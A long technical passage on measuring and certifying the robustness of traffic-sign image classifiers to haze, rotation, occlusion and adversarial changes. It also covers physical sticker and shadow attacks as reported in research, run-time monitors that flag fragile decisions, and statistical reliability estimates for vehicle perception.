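On sign 4, network B has three times the L∞ margin of network A but tolerates less haze. On sign 114, the L∞ margins are equal, but A tolerates twice as much haze as B. Network A classifies sign 4 correctly until the haze density reaches 0.623. If the haze is white, that density raises a dark pixel from 0.2 to about 0.7, an increase of 127 grey levels, whereas a worst-case change of half a grey level per pixel is enough to make A misclassify the sign.

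To convert a haze density h into a physical quantity, the tester needs the distance to the sign. In the standard model of uniform fog, h = 1 − e^(−3D/V), where D is the distance and V is the meteorological visibility. For a sign 50 metres away, network A misclassifies sign 114 when visibility falls to about 250 metres, and network B does so at about 590 metres.

The best network also depends on the weather. Paterson and colleagues' most accurate network labelled 98.8% of the clear pictures correctly, but above a haze density of about 0.7 it was less accurate than a network that had labelled 98.4% of the clear pictures correctly. Another network performed relatively well in haze but poorly with increased contrast.

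A very large haze margin can be a fault. At a density of 1 every picture is a single flat colour, and both of the most accurate networks classify it as the same speed limit, apparently 50. Signs of that class seem almost immune to haze because the networks output "50" even when no sign is visible. As with pixel changes, people have to look at the pictures and decide where the required range should end.

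### Sweeping one parameter

Suppose a tester rotates a picture of a 30 sign clockwise in steps of five degrees and records the gap between the score for 30 and the highest other score.

| Angle | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.8 |

When the tester repeats the sweep in steps of one degree, the gap is 0.4 at 16 degrees, −0.1 at 17, and positive again by 20. The first sweep suggested a margin between 25 and 30 degrees because its larger steps skipped this failure.

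A limit on the slope would have revealed the risk. If the gap can change by at most 0.6 per degree, the gap must exceed 1.5 at every tested angle when the steps are five degrees, because an untested angle may be 2.5 degrees from the nearest tested one. The gaps from 15 degrees onwards are too small. With one-degree steps, the gap only has to exceed 0.3. If every gap up to 16 degrees is at least 0.4, the sign is safe up to 16.6 degrees, and the clockwise margin lies between 16.6 and 17 degrees. The tester then has to repeat the sweep anticlockwise.

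Without a slope limit, even a very fine sweep proves nothing about the angles between those tested. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sweep from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps. Even if the classifier labels the image correctly at 30 and 30.00009 degrees, it could still misclassify it at an angle between them.

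Paterson and colleagues added increasing haze to a CIFAR-10 picture and found that the network first mislabeled it at a density of 0.0723, labeled it correctly again by 0.18, and then failed again at 0.365. Their testing procedure reported 0.365 as the margin, about five times the true value. The procedure uses binary search, which starts at 0.5 and then tries 0.25. The label at 0.25 was apparently correct, so the search never tested lower densities.

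An L∞ limit covers all smaller changes too, but a test at a haze density of 0.25 covers only that density, so the classifier could still misclassify the sign in thinner haze. Paterson and colleagues' verifier catches such failures by checking all densities from 0 up to the chosen one. Testing and verification gave the same haze margins on the 30 speed-limit signs, so these failures may be uncommon, but 30 pictures are too few to show this.

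With several parameters, a sweep needs far more points, and a random search can easily miss failures. *TSS* (2020) combines blur, shifts, contrast and brightness on ImageNet pictures. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 15.2% with 10 search attempts per picture to 6.6% with 100.

Some changes have so few possible values that a program can try them all. Mohapatra and colleagues did this on GTSRB for shifts by whole pixels and for square patches, taking less than half a second per picture. The average margin was 2.8 pixels for shifts and a width of 2.65 pixels for patches. If a sign 60 centimetres across fills 26 of the picture's 32 pixels, a patch of that width covers about 6 centimetres of the sign. A program can also try every rotation if each new pixel copies the nearest old one, but Fischer and colleagues note that this becomes infeasible with smoother interpolation.

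### Proving the whole range safe

An ordinary verifier can handle haze or rotation if the tester first works out how far each pixel value may move and treats these ranges as independent. The result is valid but almost useless, because the ranges also allow pictures in which one pixel is hazy and its neighbour is clear. Mohapatra and colleagues instead put extra layers before the network to compute the changed picture from one parameter, such as the angle of rotation. That parameter becomes the verifier's only input, so the verifier can account for the fact that all the pixels depend on it.

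For rotation, the range of angles must also be divided into small intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a verifier based on linear bounds approves a set of pictures in a single pass, it also approves every blend of them. A blend of a sign at 0 and 40 degrees looks like a double exposure, which the network may well misclassify even if it classifies both originals correctly, and the verifier could not then approve the whole range in one pass. Mohapatra and colleagues used intervals of half a degree, divided each into 100 parts, and saved time by sharing the linear bounds among the parts.

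The table gives their average results on GTSRB for a fully connected network with four layers of 256 units. Hue is in degrees on the colour wheel, and saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Independent pixel ranges | Added layers | Added layers, divided range | Failure found by grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | 0.010 | 0.38 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
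| Lightness | 0.0025 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Rotation | not given | 0.04° | 31.5° | 33.4° |

The verification gap for rotation averages only about two degrees, which is very small for such an irregular change. But the experiments measured targeted margins, using 200 pictures and one randomly chosen wrong class for each. The average rotation needed to make the classifier mistake a sign for any of the 42 wrong classes may be considerably smaller.

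DeepG, from 2019, bounds each pixel more tightly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe its three steps in *Certified geometric robustness*. First, DeepG samples some angles and fits one straight line below each pixel's sampled values and another above them. It then computes a limit on how fast the pixel's value can move away from these lines between samples. Finally, it moves the lines outwards until they enclose the pixel's value at every angle.

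Suppose a pixel has the values 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50 at 0, 1 and 2 degrees. The line 0.30 + 0.10 × angle lies on or below all three, but the pixel might dip below it in between. If the difference between pixel and line changes by at most 0.2 per degree, the program can divide the range into pieces 0.1 degrees wide and check the middle of each, so every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a checked one. If the pixel is never below the line at the checked angles, lowering the line by 0.01 makes it a valid lower bound over the whole range. The program then passes the lines for all the pixels to an ordinary verifier.

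DeepG is precise but slow. On a CIFAR-10 network that labels 74 of 100 test pictures correctly, it proved 65 safe for every rotation up to 10 degrees either way, taking about 40 minutes per picture. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues replaced its step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and proved the same number safe in 7.6 seconds per picture. Their method was faster partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) encloses each pixel's value between bent lines instead of straight ones. Bent lines fit more tightly over wide intervals, but using straight lines over narrow intervals proved more digits safe in less time.

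Training can make the proofs easier. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents a verifier fast enough to run during training and uses it to verify a driving network. According to Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way labels 80.5% of pictures correctly and has proofs for 63.2% of pictures at rotations up to 10 degrees. Yang and colleagues' verifier found proofs for at most 23% of pictures on the network without such training. None of these three studies appears to have tested German traffic signs.

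For GTSRB, there are proofs that a classifier's decision holds when part of a sign is covered. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) encode the covering patch as extra network layers. The patch can lie anywhere on the image, even between pixels, and each pixel value inside it can change by up to a fixed amount. The team tested a fully connected network with 343 ReLU units on 21 signs.

| Largest change inside the patch | Signs proved safe, 2 × 2 patch | Signs proved safe, 5 × 5 patch |
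|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 13 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 2 |

The remaining signs have counterexamples, including a 70 sign that the network misclassifies as a 30. Changing only four neighbouring pixels by up to 13 grey levels is enough to alter eight of the 21 decisions. The network is too small to indicate much about how a vehicle's classifier would behave, but the method shows that a verifier can determine in minutes whether such changes alter a decision.

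### Voting over angles instead of pixels

For networks too large for these proofs, Fischer and colleagues add random noise to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. The network classifies many randomly rotated copies, the most common label becomes the prediction, and the smoothing formula gives a radius in degrees.

Unlike adding pixel noise, rotating a picture requires interpolation, which mixes neighbouring pixels. If a car sees a sign tilted by 10 degrees and rotates the picture back, it therefore does not recover the upright picture exactly, and a certificate for rotations of the tilted picture may not cover the upright one. Fischer and colleagues bound the L2 length of this error and add a second vote, over pixel noise, to make the classifier robust to it.

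The second vote is slow. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier took almost six minutes per picture and was correct at every rotation up to 30 degrees for 25% of pictures. Ignoring the interpolation error cut the time to about one second but gave up the guarantee. When a search chose the worst of 100 random rotations, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, while accuracy with the faster vote was 85%. A manufacturer may gain a great deal from the faster version, but can't present the result as a lower bound.

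*TSS* matches the noise to each kind of change. On ImageNet, it certified 30.4% of pictures for rotations up to 30 degrees. For combined blur, shifts, contrast and brightness changes, it certified 32.8%, while 48.2% withstood a search of 100 attempts to cause a misclassification. *GSmooth* (2022) states that such methods work only for changes with simple mathematical properties, and proposes a way to extend smoothing to more complex ones.

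### Altered signs in front of a camera

An attacker who alters the sign itself can't control individual pixels in the picture, and the change has to still work after printing, in different lighting and as the car approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that these conditions defeat the attack. They photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and a trained network read most of the pictures correctly. They suggested that an adversarial pattern works only at a narrow range of scales, so a passing car would misread the sign for a moment at most.

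In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed changes to work across many viewing conditions. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from a range of distances and angles. A classifier trained on American signs classified it as a speed limit sign in all of the photographs and in 84.8% of the frames taken from a moving car. A second classifier, trained on GTSRB with American stop signs in place of the German ones, classified it as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

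Lu and colleagues replied that the experiment had cropped each sign and rescaled it to a standard size before classification, which removes much of the variation in distance. Two standard detectors, which must find the sign in the whole scene, still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt's group then designed changes against a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that the detector missed a stop sign with stickers in 63.5% of outdoor video frames. Distance and angle therefore make physical attacks harder but do not rule them out, though a result for one detector does not establish how a complete commercial system behaves.

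Later attacks leave nothing on the sign. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected light onto stop signs and misled networks up to 99% of the time across various angles and distances, but only when the surroundings were not bright. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) used a shadow instead. It changed the classifier's label for 90.5% of GTSRB pictures in digital tests, and misled the classifier more than 95% of the time in real scenes filmed by a moving camera.

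### Which margin for which question

If an attacker can alter the digital picture between camera and classifier, the L2 or L∞ margin is the right measure. For stickers, the margin should be measured by the area covered, allowing any colour inside the patch and including the whole range of distances and angles. None of the proofs above covers that combination, so for now a tester can get only upper bounds on the margin, from physical trials.

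For weather and crooked signposts, the tester should measure the margin in haze density or degrees of tilt and, if the network is small enough, prove that the label doesn't change anywhere within that margin. Average-case robustness suits sensor noise and other disturbances when the tester can estimate how often they occur. For shadows, the share of natural ones that change the label matters in ordinary driving, and the smallest one that changes it matters if someone may cast it on purpose.

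A pixel margin implies some tolerance to weather, but very little. In Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, treating the pixels as independent guaranteed tolerance to a lightness change of only 0.0025, although the network could provably withstand 0.332. Tolerance to weather doesn't guarantee any pixel margin, as sign 4 showed. Margins measured for separate conditions also don't cover those conditions combined. A sign that is classified correctly when tilted by 10 degrees, and at a haze density of 0.5, may still be misclassified when it is tilted in the haze.

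## Flagging fragile decisions while the car is driving

The measurements so far use stored pictures, on which a tester can spend seconds or hours. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, and in that time the car must also find and label the sign. A run-time monitor is a program that works alongside the classifier and flags decisions that the car should not rely on. To flag fragile decisions, it has to estimate the margin of a picture that nobody has tested.

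### The cost of an estimate

The table assumes that a forward pass takes 1 millisecond on the car's processor and a backward pass takes 2. It leaves out the first forward pass, which the car needs anyway to label the sign.

| Estimate | Extra work per frame | Extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | None | None | At best a ranking of frames |
| Score gap with a built-in slope limit | One division | Almost none | Proven lower bound |
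| Linear formula, highest rival only | One backward pass | 2 ms | Estimate |
| Bisection along that gradient | One backward and about 16 forward passes | 18 ms | Upper bound |
| DeepFool, 43 classes | About 130 passes each way | 390 ms | Upper bound |
| DDN | 1,000 passes each way | 3 s | Upper bound |

DeepFool and DDN are far too slow to run while the car is driving. The linear formula is fast enough, but it depends on a usable gradient. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained well past their best test results, the gradient of the training loss was often computed as zero for pictures far from the boundary. The monitor should therefore use the gradient of the raw scores instead, as in a gradient search.

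If the network has a built-in slope limit, the monitor needs only a constant computed in advance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) presents a program that certifies single outputs this way and has been formally proved correct. For other networks, the candidate that takes the least computation is the score gap alone, since a monitor only needs to rank the frames correctly.

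### Margin consistency

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by score gap gives the same order as ranking them by margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if every required margin r has a matching score-gap threshold that separates the images with margins up to r from the rest. A monitor needs such a threshold to flag fragile decisions correctly from the score gap.

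Suppose three signs have margins of 1, 3 and 6 grey levels and score gaps of 0.4, 1.1 and 2.5. If r is 3, a monitor that flags every gap up to 1.1 flags the first two signs and passes the third. If the second sign had a gap of 3.0 instead, any threshold high enough to flag it would also flag the third.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how closely the two rankings agree. They used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs.

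They tested 19 networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. All were trained to resist attacks, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such networks. For each of 10,000 test pictures, they estimated the L∞ margin with Croce and Hein's boundary search. These distances are upper bounds, but they look reliable. On average, the share of correctly labelled pictures with a distance above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack's measure of robust accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

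In the next table, a picture counts as fragile if its estimated margin is at most the stated size. The last column gives the share of non-fragile pictures that a monitor also flags when its threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

| Networks | Size | Kendall's correlation | Robust pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
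| 5 on ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |
| 10 on CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| Ding and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.28 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83% |

For the 30 networks in the first two rows, a randomly chosen fragile picture has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen robust one at least 93% of the time. The last two networks failed, and both were trained with methods that try to enlarge the margins directly, which may have weakened the link between margin and score gap. But a network that Ding and colleagues trained for L2 reached a correlation of 0.66, so such training does not always have this effect.

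As a remedy, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network, with five layers of 512 units, to predict a "pseudo-margin" from the values in the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 pictures whose margins had been estimated, holding back a fifth for validation. The correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for Xu and colleagues'. The share of robust pictures flagged fell to 51% and 33%, respectively. These are large improvements, but both shares are still higher than for any of the 30 networks that needed no remedy.

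Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the score gap follows the margin because robust training makes the hidden layers preserve distances near the decision boundary, up to a constant factor. A limit on the gap's slope would not be enough on its own. With a limit of 5, one sign could have a margin of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9, and another a margin of 0.3 and a gap of only 0.5. Both are within the limit, but the sign with the smaller margin has the larger gap.

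Each network needs its own threshold. Catching 95% of the fragile pictures took a threshold of 1.2 on one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 on another. The search for a threshold needs only a sample of pictures. With a sample of 500, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the robust accuracy of the margin-consistent networks quite closely.

### Why ordinary training is different

Ngnawé and colleagues left out networks with standard training because attacks of the usual sizes succeed on every picture, leaving a monitor no robust decisions to distinguish from fragile ones. This reason is weaker for traffic signs. Bosman and colleagues' convolutional network A, which had standard training, withstood attacks of up to 4 grey levels on about a quarter of the GTSRB signs, so a monitor could in principle pick out the signs that are robust to attacks of that size.

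Ordinary training does not control how steeply the scores change around each picture, so two signs with the same score gap may have very different margins. Long training may also remove the information that the monitor needs. When training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training pictures, the hidden values for pictures in the same class tend to move towards a single point. The score gaps then become more alike, even if the margins do not. Ngnawé and colleagues identify this as a risk for robustly trained networks too.

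No published work appears to measure margin consistency on GTSRB. Before using the score gap as a monitor, a manufacturer would have to search for the margins of several hundred signs on its own network and check how well they correlate with the gap.

### Running a verifier on every frame

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020, with a later version in 2023) proposed a more direct check in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. While the network is in use, a verifier tries to prove that no L∞ change up to a fixed size alters the current decision. If it finds no proof, the monitor rejects the image. This takes one verifier query per image, whereas measuring the margin would take a binary search.

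An exact verifier took 11 seconds per query on a handwritten-digit network with only 100 units. A faster verifier, which stops when its bounds are too loose, took about a quarter of a second. It proved margins between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, but in some cases it proved none. A query on a convolutional digit network also took about a quarter of a second on a desktop processor. A car at 50 km/h travels more than three metres in that time. Liu and colleagues did not use a graphics processor, so faster versions are likely.

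A cascade can save time by running fast proofs first. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) applies this separately to each wrong class. If a fast bound rules out 39 of the 42 wrong traffic-sign classes, only the other three need a slower verifier. Easy frames finish early, but the car's software must still allow time for the slowest frame or treat a time-out as a warning.

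### Setting the threshold

Liu and colleagues tested their monitor on 100 digits the classifier had labelled correctly and 100 it had labelled wrongly. With a required margin of 0.010, the monitor rejected 3 of the correct decisions and 75 of the wrong ones. If a traffic-sign monitor had the same rates, and the classifier mislabelled 200 of 10,000 frames, the monitor would reject 150 of the 200 wrong decisions and 294 of the 9,800 correct ones.

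| Required margin | Errors caught | False alarms | Frames flagged | Errors among accepted frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 98 | 0 | 98 | 102 of 9,902 (1.03%) |
| 0.010 | 150 | 294 | 444 | 50 of 9,556 (0.52%) |
| 0.014 | 194 | 1,274 | 1,468 | 6 of 8,532 (0.07%) |

Raising the requirement from 0.010 to 0.014 catches 44 more errors but adds 980 false alarms, or about 22 for each additional error caught. The zero in the first row is based on 100 correct decisions, so the true false alarm rate could still be about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 false alarms.

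The value of an alarm also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If it mislabelled only 20 of the 10,000 frames, a requirement of 0.010 would catch 15 errors and raise 299 false alarms. Only one alarm in 21 would then point to a real error, compared with about a third in the first case, even though the monitor is the same.

If 1,000 of 10,000 frames were fragile, a fragility monitor that performed as well as the best CIFAR-10 network did in L∞ would catch 950 of them and also flag about 1,190 robust frames.

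The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors by how much safety they add and how often they needlessly make the perception system unavailable. Ignoring one frame does little harm if the sign stays in view, but braking at every alarm would be dangerous.

### Fragile and wrong are different things

A wrong answer can have a large margin. In Liu and colleagues' test, a quarter of the wrong decisions met the required margin of 0.010. Similarly, the speed-limit networks that label a uniformly hazy picture as "50" may well give the same label after small changes to the picture.

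An ordinarily trained network's correct answers also often have small margins. The same attacks lowered network A's accuracy by 66.1 percentage points, so it labels at least 66.1% of all signs correctly but with margins of at most 4 grey levels. A monitor that required a margin of more than 4 grey levels would flag all of these signs. Even if it also flagged all of the 7.3% of signs that the network mislabels, nine out of ten alarms would be for correctly labelled signs. On the PGD-trained version, the corresponding share is 43%.

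On all 34 networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the average proven margin was larger for correct decisions than for wrong ones. For the convolutional digit network, it was 0.0175 for correct decisions and 0.0064 for wrong ones. A plausible reason is that many errors involve ambiguous pictures, which lie near the boundary between two classes. The evidence is limited, because each network's averages cover only ten correctly classified and ten misclassified pictures, and 31 of the networks classify handwritten digits.

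The link is stronger for pictures altered by attacks that search for the smallest possible change, because these stop just across the boundary. With a required margin of 0.010, the monitor rejected all digits altered by two such attacks. But on a CIFAR-10 network that labelled only 73.66% of pictures correctly, pictures altered by the one-step FGSM attack had the same average proven margin as correctly labelled ones.

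An attacker who knows about the monitor can push the picture further past the boundary. To make this harder, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the margins of recent pictures follow the usual bell curve. When they mixed attacked and ordinary digits at random, the combined monitor rejected on average only 28 of 400 attacked digits. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test attackers who try to keep the score gap large.

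A monitor can learn to catch a classifier's errors from examples of them. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues (2022) argue that a confidence threshold misses the most dangerous errors, those the classifier makes with high confidence. They ran a trained classifier on new pictures, marked the ones with high loss, and trained a second network to recognise such pictures.

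On photographs of clothing, this monitor rejected 3,709 of 10,000 pictures, including 988 of the classifier's 1,196 errors and 2,721 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. The error rate was 12.0% across all the pictures and 3.3% among those the monitor accepted. Scholz and colleagues also tested the method on GTSRB, and report that it cut the error rate by up to a factor of ten across their experiments.

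### The chance of error over several frames

A car usually films a sign many times as it approaches. If a monitor had an independent 3% chance of flagging each correctly labelled frame, a sign filmed 30 times would have a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the frames are not independent, since dirt on the lens or fog affects all of them.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, estimate the chance that a traffic sign label is wrong without looking inside the classifier. Their program, an uncertainty wrapper, uses a decision tree to sort frames into groups by conditions such as rain or darkness. It then counts the errors in each group on a separate calibration set and computes an upper limit on the group's error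 rate with 99.9% confidence.

The newer version also uses the earlier frames of the same sign. It takes a majority vote over the labels so far and gives the decision tree four more facts:

- the share of frames that agree with the vote
- the number of frames
- the number of different labels
- the total certainty of the frames that agree.

For the test, Groß and colleagues used the picture series in the GTSRB training set and added nine kinds of disturbance, including haze, motion blur and a steamed-up lens. They used weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations. On series of ten frames, the classifier mislabelled 7.89% of single frames. The majority vote was wrong 5.57% of the time on average, and 3.69% of the time by the tenth frame. In 65.9% of cases, the wrapper could give its lowest estimate, at most a 0.72% chance of error.

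Multiplying the error chances of single frames gives a far too optimistic result. Three frames with an 8% chance of error each would appear to have a combined chance of only 0.05%. When Groß and colleagues tested this rule, it understated the real error rate much more than any other rule they tried. Using the highest error chance of any frame was safe but too cautious. The wrapper did better than both on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of error and the outcome, so lower is better. It scored 0.036, compared with 0.049 for multiplication and 0.059 for the highest-chance rule.

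The 99.9% confidence is weaker than it sounds because a group could contain very few different signs. Each group needs at least 200 calibration frames, but Groß and colleagues made 28 versions of every ten-frame series, so a single physical sign contributes 280 frames. The method also does not measure fragility, so a sign with a tiny margin, photographed in clear weather, falls into a group with a low error rate. An attacker could exploit this.

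### Other monitors for traffic signs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) lists 16 monitors, five of them tested on GTSRB. Most of the five look for unfamiliar pictures. One of these, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka), records which units are active for the training pictures and checks whether a new picture produces a similar pattern. *Insufficiency-Driven DNN Error Detection in the Context of SOTIF* (Hacker and Seewig, 2023) combines several checks, including the classifier's confidence and its response to small perturbations, and trains another model to weigh the results.

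*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent monitor, which checks whether a sign's pixel colours are distributed like those of training pictures with the predicted label. Its flags feed into a model of the vehicle's overall safety. In one case, a flag raised the estimated probability of a critical recognition failure from 4% to 54%, although speed and distance were normal. In ten published cases, the monitor flagged all six wrong labels and two of the four right ones. These cases were selected, so they do not give a detection rate. The monitor would probably miss a worst-case change of a few grey levels, which hardly alters the distribution.

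Schotschneider and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that no single monitor covers every risk. They attribute the gaps partly to separate research communities working on different parts of the problem. A car could run several monitors at once, but their false alarms add up. If three monitors each flag 3% of the correctly labelled frames, and never the same ones, the car loses 9% of those frames.

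## From single decisions to the reliability of a vehicle's perception

A run-time monitor checks one frame at a time, but a manufacturer has to vouch for how its cars classify every sign they will pass. Margins measured on a few hundred stored images can support that claim only with assumptions about which images the cars' cameras will capture, how errors in successive frames are related, and how the rest of the car uses the labels.

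### Weighting decisions by how often they occur

Software engineers call the mix of inputs that a program meets in use its operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine this profile with measurements of local robustness. They divide the space of possible pictures into small cells and compute

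λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + …

Opᵢ is the probability that the next picture falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of pictures in that cell that the classifier mislabels. The sum λ is the probability that the classifier mislabels the next picture. The following invented example uses three driving conditions instead of cells.

| Condition | Share of sign pictures (Op) | Share mislabelled (λ) | Contribution |
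|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Rain | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Low sun or dusk | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| All pictures | 100% | | 0.73% |

Low sun and dusk account for more than two thirds of the errors but only 5% of the pictures. In a winter month with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, the same classifier would mislabel 1.81% of pictures. A tester could also include only dangerous errors in the sum, such as reading a 30 as an 80.

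Margins enter through λᵢ. If a proof shows that a correct decision holds throughout a cell, λᵢ is 0 for that cell. If the proof covers only part of the cell, the tester can count the rest as mislabelled, a cautious rule that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest in an extended version of the method. (Their wording sets λᵢ to the proved part, presumably by a slip.)

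This rule is almost useless for pictures. Suppose a cell extends 3 grey levels in each direction from a 32-by-32 colour picture, which has 3072 values, and the proved L∞ margin is 2. The proof covers two thirds of the range of each value, but only (2/3)^3072 of the cell, or about 10^-541. In practice, both studies estimate λᵢ by sampling pictures from the cell. This measures average-case robustness, so λ doesn't indicate how the car would fare against an attacker.

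Each cell must be small enough that all the pictures in it have the same true label. Dong and colleagues estimate the largest suitable L∞ radius for CIFAR-10 at 0.106, or 27 grey levels. Even at that size there would be far too many cells to list, so Zhao and colleagues use a second network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. On CIFAR-10 they tested the 23,000 most frequent cells, at about seven seconds per cell, and obtained a λ of 23.4%, compared with the network's ordinary test error of 8.5%. Weighting the cells by frequency lowered the average only from 23.8% to 23.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 10.7% to 3.7% on handwritten digits.

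The simplest experiment, on points in a square that belong to two classes, raises doubts about the method. The test error is 1.80% and λ is 0.49%, although both should estimate the same probability if the test points represent the operational profile. One likely reason is that the method gives a cell with no labelled point the label the classifier chooses most often there, so a classifier that is wrong throughout the cell counts as right. The published upper bound on λ, 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence, also looks too tight. It follows from the published variance only if that number is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the formula gives about 0.9%.

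The weights are hard to obtain for traffic signs. GTSRB contains only daytime pictures, so a profile estimated from it would give night driving no weight. Even a manufacturer with a large fleet may lack the data. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page of safety statistics, that its fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, lighting or traffic density. A rough profile is still useful for deciding what to test first. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that a search that ignores the profile may use its limited resources on adversarial examples that hardly ever occur in use.

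### A guarantee from random samples

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do without cells. They draw pictures at random and measure the margin and the softmax confidence of each. Suppose that no sampled picture with a confidence of at least κ has a margin below ρ. Then, for new pictures from the same source,

P(margin below ρ, given a confidence of at least κ) < ε / p_min.

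The number p_min is a lower limit on the share of all pictures that reach the confidence κ, and ε is an error level the tester chooses. The guarantee can fail if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, which happens with probability at most δ.

For ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the method needs 989,534 pictures. If it finds no counterexample, fewer than 1% of decisions with a confidence of at least κ have a margin below ρ. The sample size does not depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. A tester who fixed ρ and κ in advance would need only about 46,000 pictures to show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than one decision in 10,000 has both a confidence of at least κ and a margin below ρ. The larger sample lets the tester choose ρ and κ after seeing the results.

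The sample also gives a lower bound on the margin of a new sign, which is the smallest margin among the sampled signs that the classifier labelled with at least as much confidence. If three sampled signs had confidences of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99 and margins of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels, a new sign with a confidence of 0.80 would get a bound of 2 grey levels. Unlike a verifier's result, this bound may be wrong for any particular sign.

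The guarantee also depends on how accurate the margins in the sample are. Blohm and colleagues used a gradient search for the sample of 989,534 pictures, so the result puts an upper limit on how often that search would find a close counterexample, not on how often one exists. With a verifier based on linear bounds, they used 31,635 pictures and accepted a limit of 5% instead of 1%.

In tests on networks that classify digits and CIFAR-10 images, unseen pictures agreed with the guarantee in 211 of 230 trials. There weren't enough independent pictures, so new ones were made by adding noise to existing ones. Some of the 19 failures may be due to this substitution.

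A mismatch between the sample and the road weakens the guarantee quickly. If no set of pictures differs in probability by more than Λ between the two, the limit becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). In the example above, a Λ of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 12%. At 0.005 the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Snow-covered signs would cause this if they made up 0.5% of the pictures on the road and none of the sample.

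GTSRB is too small for this method, because its 51,840 pictures show only about 1,700 signs. If a tester used one picture of each sign and every picture had the required margin, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.18% of signs fall short. Even that bound holds only if the 1,700 signs are a random sample of the signs the car will pass.

### From one frame to a drive past the sign

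Both methods treat successive inputs as independent, and Zhao and colleagues note that their measure needs a new definition for traffic signs. A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second, so a sign it can read from 40 metres away stays readable for about 2.9 seconds, or 86 frames at 30 frames per second.

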